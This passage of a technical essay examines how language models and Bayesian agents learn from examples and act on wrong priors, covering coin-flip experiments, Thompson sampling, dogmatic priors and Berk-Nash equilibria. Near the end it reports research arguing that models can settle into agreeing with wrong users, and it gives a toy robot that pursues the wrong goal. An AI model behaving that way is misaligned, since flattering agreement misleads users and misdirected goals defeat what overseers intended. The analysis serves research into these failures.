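With flipped labels, the model has to infer the rule from the examples. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead stated the rule in the prompt and varied how common the task was. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is commonly used online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded messages with this shift much better than those with less common shifts, though the procedure is no harder for any other number.

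The prompt named the shift, so slow identification of the task can't be the main reason. More likely, GPT-4 had seen too few examples of the rare shifts to learn to decode them reliably. Li and Teng's bound allows this, since large errors on rare tasks add little to the average training loss.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With the common shift, it was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. A Bayesian who couldn't read the letters reliably would show the same pattern, because it would rely partly on which sentences are likely. This helps with ordinary sentences but causes errors on strange ones. In 2024 the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It was much better at rare variants of tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer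 was probable.

### Estimating a model's prior from coin flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that several open models assign to "heads" and "tails", read directly from the models, with those given by Bayes's rule. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a 60% to 80% chance even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing the models example flips was more effective than stating the bias. Three flips improved predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them exact.

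A model's first prediction shows the mean of its prior but not how much evidence it would take to shift that prior. Beta(0.7, 0.3) and Beta(70, 30) both give heads a 70% chance, but after ten tails in a row the first gives 6% and the second 64%. To measure how the models update, the team showed them 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and the rest from one that does so 25% of the time. They then fitted a modified Beta rule that multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1 this is Bayes's rule for a coin whose bias never changes. With a lower γ, old flips lose influence and the total count levels off at 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of how many flips the model uses.

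| Model | γ, base model | Flips used | γ, instruction-tuned | Flips used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |

With γ = 0.88 and a fixed 75% coin, the prediction would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, however many flips the model saw. With γ = 0.47, the standard deviation would be about 26 points. With Laplace's rule, it would fall to about 4 points after 100 flips.

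Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes's rule and that most of their errors come from poor priors, but the fitted values suggest that the updating is also far from Bayes's rule for a fixed coin. The coin in this test did change, and discounting old flips can be correct if the prior allows for changes, as with the coins that had a 1% chance of replacement. But using fewer than two flips would make sense only if the coin changed on almost every flip. Larger models were no better at this, and in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest was often worse than the smaller ones.

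*BayesBench* (2026) compares newer models with Laplace's rule on coins with a fixed probability of heads, showing one flip per turn for 100 turns. Smaller models' estimates often stay too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often move too far towards 0% or 100%. The overconfidence might come partly from the wording, because the prompt asks the model to predict the next flip. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, so a model trained to put nearly all its probability on its best guess would look overconfident even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

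### Unfamiliar instructions

A prompt usually contains an instruction as well as examples, and either can be unfamiliar. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse the two cases separately. They assume a finite list of pretraining tasks, examples that are independent given the task, and a positive KL divergence between any two tasks. If the prompt uses a familiar instruction for a familiar task, they prove that the model's error after N examples is eventually at most

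βe^(−αN) + ε.

The rate α depends on the rival task that is hardest to rule out, β combines fixed effects such as the prior, and ε is the difference between the real model and the ideal predictor.

Suppose a user writes "×" but wants addition. If pretraining never paired that symbol with addition, the instruction has zero likelihood under the right task, and Bayes's rule would immediately give that task zero probability. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the network's response changes smoothly between familiar and unfamiliar instructions, so the unfamiliar one carries only a finite penalty. This assumption is about how the network extrapolates, which the pretraining distribution doesn't determine.

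Under that assumption, using one strange instruction throughout lowers the log odds of the right task by a fixed amount, which enough examples can offset. If the instruction lowers them by 10 nats and each example raises them by 0.2, 50 examples offset the reduction. If every example has its own misleading instruction, the reductions add up too. With a reduction of 0.15 nats per example, the log odds rise only a quarter as fast, and with 0.25 nats, more examples make the right task less probable.

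The team tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba, with up to 50 examples of three-digit addition. When "×" replaced "+" in every example, the probabilities of the correct digits became steadier with more examples. When the symbol varied among "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities kept fluctuating even with many examples. This agrees with the theory, but the test used a single fixed problem, and nobody can check whether Qwen's training data ever paired these symbols with addition.

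The choice of examples also affects accuracy. In another test, Qwen3-235B-A22B had to infer a rule linking countries to sports. It was right 60% of the time with eight distinctive examples and 20% of the time with eight ambiguous ones. Adding ambiguous examples didn't help, since the model was right 27% of the time with just two.

Trained networks can update far more slowly than is ideal. In a controlled experiment, small transformers had to identify whether a task was addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17, where numbers wrap around after 16. When a quarter of the examples distinguished the tasks, the exact posterior's error after 64 examples was about one in 100 million. The transformers' error was still 4.8%, although they had been trained on all three tasks.

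### Building a missing task from familiar steps

If a task has zero pretraining probability, the ideal predictor can't select it, however many examples it sees. Tong and colleagues point out that a model may still carry out the task in steps if each step is a familiar task. They trained five small transformers on three rules modulo 17: x + 1, 2x and x − 3. The new task was 2x − 1, the result of applying the three rules in that order.

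| Method | Error after 1 example | Error after 64 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Three familiar steps | 45.6% | 0.8% |
| Three steps, two of them unfamiliar | 87.7% | 89.8% |

The direct answers were slightly worse than random guessing, which would be wrong 94.1% of the time. This is to be expected from a learner limited to the training rules, because x + 1 agrees with 2x − 1 for only one of the 17 inputs, x − 3 agrees for one other, and 2x never agrees.

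The plan in the last row has the same length and also leads to 2x − 1, but it begins with x + 2 and then 2x − 2, neither of which was in training. Its failure shows that writing down intermediate results works only when the steps themselves are familiar. Tong and colleagues also prove that the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, plus terms for the model's departure from the ideal, so one unreliable step can make a long plan fail.

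Llama-3.2-3B showed the same contrast on seven-digit addition. Compared with answering directly, it did better with a plan made of operations the team had trained it on and worse with a plan that required unfamiliar operations.

Composition doesn't change the model's prior over single tasks, because the plan supplies what the prior lacks. In these experiments, the researchers wrote the plan and the prompts included examples of each step, so the results don't show whether a model could find a suitable plan on its own. The researchers used AI tools for the proofs, code and analysis, which they say they checked.

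### Why models keep to the old meanings

A low prior, imperfect use of the context or post-training could make a model slow to follow examples. A low prior alone delays learning but doesn't lower the level the model finally reaches. A low prior is consistent with the order in which Kossen and colleagues' models learned ordinary, arbitrary and flipped labels, and with the success of many-shot prompts. It doesn't explain the early plateau in confidence well.

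Giving less weight to older examples could produce a plateau. Kossen and colleagues switched between ordinary and flipped labels partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of both, the models' predictions favoured whichever kind came last. Suppose that each example provides 1.76 nats when new and that this evidence shrinks by a factor γ with each later example, while the preference stored in the weights stays at full strength. The total evidence can't exceed 1.76/(1 − γ). This limit is 17.6 nats with γ = 0.9, which is enough to overcome a prior of one in a million, but 8.8 nats with γ = 0.8, which is too little however many examples the prompt contains.

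This explanation works only if the initial preference doesn't fade along with the examples. In Gupta and colleagues' formula, the initial counts fade as fast as old flips do, so forgetting makes new flips change a model's predictions more. The coin results therefore show that models give old evidence too little weight, but not that this makes their predictions slower to change.

The clearest evidence on the effect of post-training comes from Wei and colleagues, who compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. When the labels in the examples were flipped, Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance. Tuning had made the model rely more on what labels usually mean. Flan-PaLM was still better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels, so its general ability to learn from examples had not declined.

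Symbol tuning, a different kind of fine-tuning, trains a model on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it must learn their meaning from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that this restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the tuning data contained none.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because Kossen and colleagues also found the plateau in models without instruction tuning. Examples can also bring back some behaviours that post-training had suppressed. Arora and colleagues' fitted curves predict when this will happen, as one would expect if post-training had lowered the prior probability of those behaviours without excluding them. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the base and tuned versions of one model hundreds of flipped examples, varying their order and recording the probabilities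 throughout. A low prior would delay the rise in confidence, while fading evidence would limit how high confidence could go.

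## Acting on a wrong prior

In every case so far, the learner's predictions have not affected its observations. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time keeps producing evidence of its bias, even to a learner that is almost certain it is fair. But an agent's actions affect what it observes. If its prior makes an action look bad, it may never take that action, and so never see the evidence that would correct the prior.

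### An arm that the agent never tries

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms in each of 100 rounds. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives either 0.9 every time, with prior probability p, or 0.1 every time, so trying it once reveals which.

If the agent tries B in the first round and B is good, it stays with B and earns 90 units. If B is bad, it goes back to A and earns 0.1 + 99 × 0.5 = 49.6. An agent that never tries B earns 50. Trying B is therefore worthwhile only if

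90p + 49.6(1 − p) > 50, or p > 1/101.

With p = 0.001, trying B earns 49.64 on average, so the optimal agent chooses A in all 100 rounds. If B is in fact the good arm, the agent misses out on 40 units.

The agent's belief about B never changes, because A pays 0.5 under both tasks and each payment adds log(1/1) = 0 to the log odds. Waiting only makes B harder to justify. With n rounds left, trying B is worthwhile only if p exceeds 1/(n + 1), and this threshold rises as the episode runs out. With more than 999 rounds left, even p = 0.001 is enough to justify trying B. But if the agent discounts future rewards by 1% for every round of delay, the threshold is 1/101 even in an episode that never ends.

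The bound on a predictor's excess log loss does not protect the agent here. The agent predicts every payment it sees perfectly, so its excess log loss is zero and checking its model reveals nothing surprising. The 40 units do not appear in its data.

Errors in the other direction correct themselves. An agent that wrongly expects B to be good tries it once, loses 0.4 units and returns to A. An overly pessimistic agent can lose a hundred times as much.

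Once a network meta-trained on this problem has learned to choose A, it rarely chooses B during training, so training barely constrains how it responds to a reward of 0.9 from B. Even if a user forced it to try B, the network might not keep choosing it.

### Thompson sampling under a wrong prior

Many practical agents don't compute the optimal plan. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one task at random from the posterior in each round and takes the best action for that task. In the two-arm problem with p = 0.001, an agent using this method tries B with probability 0.001 per round, so it has a 9.5% chance of trying B at some point in the episode. If B is good, the agent still misses about 38 of the 40 units on average.

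Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the effect of a wrong prior on Thompson sampling. If tasks come from the true prior, then

difference in expected reward ≤ 2H² × TV × r.

H is the number of rounds, and r is the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two arms in the same task. TV is the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's prior, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors assign to the same set of tasks.

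The proof has three steps. First, the posteriors computed from the two priors differ by at most 2 × TV on average after any number of rounds. Second, Thompson sampling draws its actions directly from the posterior, so the chance that the wrong prior changes the agent's choices at some point in H rounds is at most 2H × TV. Third, changing those choices can reduce the total reward by at most H × r.

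Suppose B is good in 0.2% of episodes, but the agent's prior probability for this is 0.1%. TV is then 0.001 and r is 0.4, so the bound is 8 units. The actual difference is about 0.03 units, and the agent does better with the wrong prior, because B is so rarely good that Thompson sampling explores it too much under either prior.

The bound can't be much improved in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which acting on the wrong one loses about H² × TV/2 in reward when mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is a quarter of the upper bound. Their construction needs far more arms than rounds, and they hope that a finer analysis will give better bounds for particular families of priors.

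No agent can lose more than H × r, so the bound is informative only if TV is below 1/(2H), which is 0.005 for 100 rounds. The bound is therefore useful only for priors that are nearly right. For a user whose arm B is always good, TV is 0.999 and the bound is about 8,000 units, although the agent can lose at most 40.

Simchowitz and colleagues argue that a common defence of Bayesian agents, that any "grain of truth" in the prior is enough in the long run, has little bearing on short episodes. For example, a news site may get only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

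### Correct, wrong and re-estimated priors

The team compared agents in three simulated problems. In the simplest, an agent chose among six arms over ten rounds. The arms formed two groups of three, and mean rewards within a group had a correlation of 0.9, so a good result from one arm suggested that the other two in its group were also good. The wrong prior treated all six arms as independent and gave them the same mean.

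Two other agents re-estimated their priors from earlier episodes. One learned only the average reward of each arm, while the other also learned the correlations. Both soon did better than the agent with the wrong prior. After 5,000 episodes of exploration, the agent that learned the correlations earned about as much per episode as one with the correct prior, but the agent that learned only averages levelled off well below that. In the second problem, where rewards depended on features of the actions that changed, an agent that re-estimated its prior again did about as well as one with the correct prior.

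The third problem had 20 arms and 16 possible tasks, each with a different best arm. Four tasks made up 90% of episodes, but the wrong prior treated all 16 as equally likely. The other four arms always gave little reward but quickly revealed the task. Thompson sampling never chose them, even with the correct prior, because they weren't the best arm in any task. An agent that looked one step ahead did choose them, because it valued the information they would provide. With the correct prior, this agent got much more reward than any version of Thompson sampling. A correct prior therefore doesn't guarantee good exploration if the agent doesn't look ahead.

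### How re-estimation repairs a prior

Suppose B is good in 30% of the episodes in use, but the two-arm agent still has p = 0.001. A designer makes it try B once at the start of each of the next 100 episodes. About 30 of these tries return 0.9, so the designer can replace 0.001 with roughly 0.3, and from then on the agent tries B on its own. The forced tries lose 0.4 units in each of the 70 episodes where B is bad, or 28 units in total, and gain 40 units in each of the other 30, or 1,200 in total.

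Without the forced tries, the agent would record 100 episodes of arm A and have no data with which to revise its estimate for B. The exploration must also provide enough data to estimate the prior. If each arm's chance of paying out comes from a Beta distribution, one pull per episode is enough to estimate only its mean, and Simchowitz and colleagues need at least two pulls of the same arm to estimate its spread. In their guarantees, halving the permitted TV requires four times as many episodes. For normal priors with unknown correlations, doubling the number of arms can require 16 times as many.

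These guarantees assume that tasks are drawn independently from one fixed distribution of a known form. If the tasks change over time, the estimate describes the old ones. If the form is too simple, more data can't make up for it, as with the agent that ignored correlations. *Modified Meta-Thompson Sampling for Linear Bandits and Its Bayes Regret Analysis* (2024) explicitly states the remaining assumption, that the unknown prior is itself drawn from a known "meta-prior". This meta-prior is the same kind of fixed top level as in the example of the mints.

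Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, extend the method to tasks in which each action also affects later situations. Their agent uses a broad, uninformative prior on the early tasks, estimates the values of actions in each task and averages the estimates to get a new prior mean. A second version also estimates the prior's variance and then widens it, because an estimate that is too small by chance would make the agent too sure of its prior on later tasks. When the variance is known, the learned prior gives a better guarantee than the uninformative one only after enough tasks, and the number required grows roughly as the square of the number of steps in an episode.

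All these agents have an explicit prior that a separate procedure can overwrite, whereas a meta-trained network would usually need fine-tuning on the newly estimated mix of tasks.

### Dogmatic priors

A universal prior can only delay learning in prediction, because it gives every computable task some probability. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that this isn't enough for an agent. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that has a universal prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward.

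Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, such as always choosing arm A, and any universal prior. They add an environment that behaves exactly as the prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives zero reward forever, which they call "hell". The new prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the original prior weight ε/2. It is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive probability.

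While the agent follows the policy, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions, so the probability of the hell environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, the agent is permanently 99% certain that deviating leads to hell and values any deviation at less than 0.01. It therefore keeps choosing A as long as it expects A to give a reward of more than 0.01 per round.

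The same change does little harm to a predictor. The original universal prior keeps a weight of 0.005, so the extra log loss is at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits in total. Leike and Hutter also note that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value still converges to the truth. The agent learns the true value of arm A but nothing about arm B.

Dogmatic priors don't trap every agent. One that cares only about the next reward isn't deterred by later punishment, so it still succeeds at predicting sequences. In some environments no mistake is permanent, and a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally. The problem is otherwise general, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves the dogmatic-prior result for any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments, after a suitable change of weights.

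The construction is artificial, and Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, although they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A training loop could still produce a similar prior by accident. If leaving a standard procedure ended nearly every training episode with no further reward, the trained agent would have good reason never to leave it. In the two-arm problem, if a bad arm B stopped all further reward, trying it would risk 50 units instead of 0.4, and p would have to exceed 5/9 instead of 1/101 for the trial to be worthwhile.

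Adding exploration to the agent can remove the prior's lasting influence. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible from its current situation in every computable environment. But BayesExp sometimes takes actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard inside a trap, where rewards are low but no available action would do better.

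### When beliefs and actions sustain each other

A universal prior includes the true environment. If a prior excludes it, then by Berk's theorem the posterior concentrates on the closest environment the prior does include, provided that the agent doesn't influence the data. When the agent's actions produce the data, which environment is closest depends on those actions.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a stable combination of belief and behaviour for this case. It has to meet two conditions:

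- The agent's strategy is optimal given its belief.
- The belief gives probability only to the tasks with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, where the divergence for each action counts in proportion to how often the strategy takes that action.

Their example of an instructor shows how the two can support each other. A student performs twice, with each performance drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. After the first, the instructor either praises or criticises the student, which has no effect on the second. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of the feedback plus noise, which ignores regression to the mean.

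If she praises everyone above average and criticises everyone else, those she criticises improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and those she praises get worse by 0.8. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, so she starts to criticise some good performances too. Only her dislike of giving undeserved feedback stops her from criticising everyone. If giving such feedback lowers her utility by two units per standard deviation of distance from the average, she ends up criticising everyone who scores less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, or 81% of students. Those she still praises did exceptionally well the first time, so they get worse by 1.43 standard deviations on average, which seems to confirm that praise does harm.

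Unlike the two-arm agent, the instructor sees plenty of results from both actions, so more experiments of the same kind wouldn't correct her. She would learn that her feedback has no effect if her model allowed the first performance to have no influence on the second.

An agent may also never settle on one action. In another example, a monopolist can charge 2, and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10 and sell 2. He believes that sales fall along a straight line as the price rises, but his prior rules out any line steep enough to pass through both points. If he always charges 2, the best-fitting line his prior allows predicts that he would sell 10 units at the higher price, for revenue of 100 instead of 68. He therefore switches to 10, sees how little he sells and switches back. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which he charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36.

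Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of agents who maximise their current payoff converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They don't prove that it will converge, and Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, point out that a wrong model and self-generated data can together lead to cycles. An equilibrium also doesn't always involve bad decisions. A taxpayer who wrongly thinks her marginal tax rate is constant can still choose exactly the right amount of work, because her estimate of the rate is right on average for the income she earns.

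In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to language models. They start with all possible actions and repeatedly remove any that could not be justified by a belief learned from the remaining actions. The surviving actions include those that form cycles, such as the monopolist's two prices. They argue that a model unable to distinguish a user's approval from a correct answer can settle into agreeing with users who are wrong, and they report that experiments on six model families match their predictions. The match is weak evidence for the mechanism because the researchers chose the set of beliefs in the analysis, and training that rewarded agreement could produce the same behaviour.

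### Priors over what earns reward

Training tasks can also differ in which outcomes earn reward, and the posterior over tasks then determines what the agent pursues as well as what it expects. In the problem with 16 tasks, each task had a different best arm. Thompson sampling with the correct prior usually began with one of the four arms that were most often best, but with the wrong prior it spread its first choices evenly over all 16. Once the agents had identified the task from the payments, they all chose the best arm.

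The outcome is different if the agent doesn't see its reward. Suppose a robot can deliver a red or a blue block. In 99% of its training episodes only red earned reward, and in the other 1% only blue did. Before it acts, it receives signals that each indicate the right colour 90% of the time, independently of one another. In the current episode blue is right, and every signal indicates blue.

| Signals for blue | Probability that blue earns reward | Block delivered |
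|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Red |
| 1 | 8% | Red |
| 2 | 45% | Red |
| 3 | 88% | Blue |

With only one or two signals, the robot delivers red blocks all day, and nothing it observes changes its choice. If it could see its reward, it would switch to blue as soon as the first red block earned nothing. If blue had never earned reward in training, an ideal robot would keep delivering red however many signals it received.

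In this model, the robot's goal is always to earn as much reward as possible, and only its belief about how to earn it is wrong. An observer who saw only the deliveries might still conclude that its goal was red blocks. The example shows that a wrong prior over rewards is enough to make a capable agent pursue the wrong thing, and that evidence can redirect the agent if its prior assigns some probability to the true rewards.

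It doesn't show that trained networks represent goals in this way. If red earned reward in every training episode, a network that delivers red because it expects reward and one that delivers red whatever the evidence would behave identically in training. Giving the network strong evidence that blue earns reward is only a partial test. If it switches to blue, it is behaving as if its choice of colour depended on a belief about reward. If it keeps delivering red, the test can't show whether its prior excluded blue or it pursues red regardless of reward.
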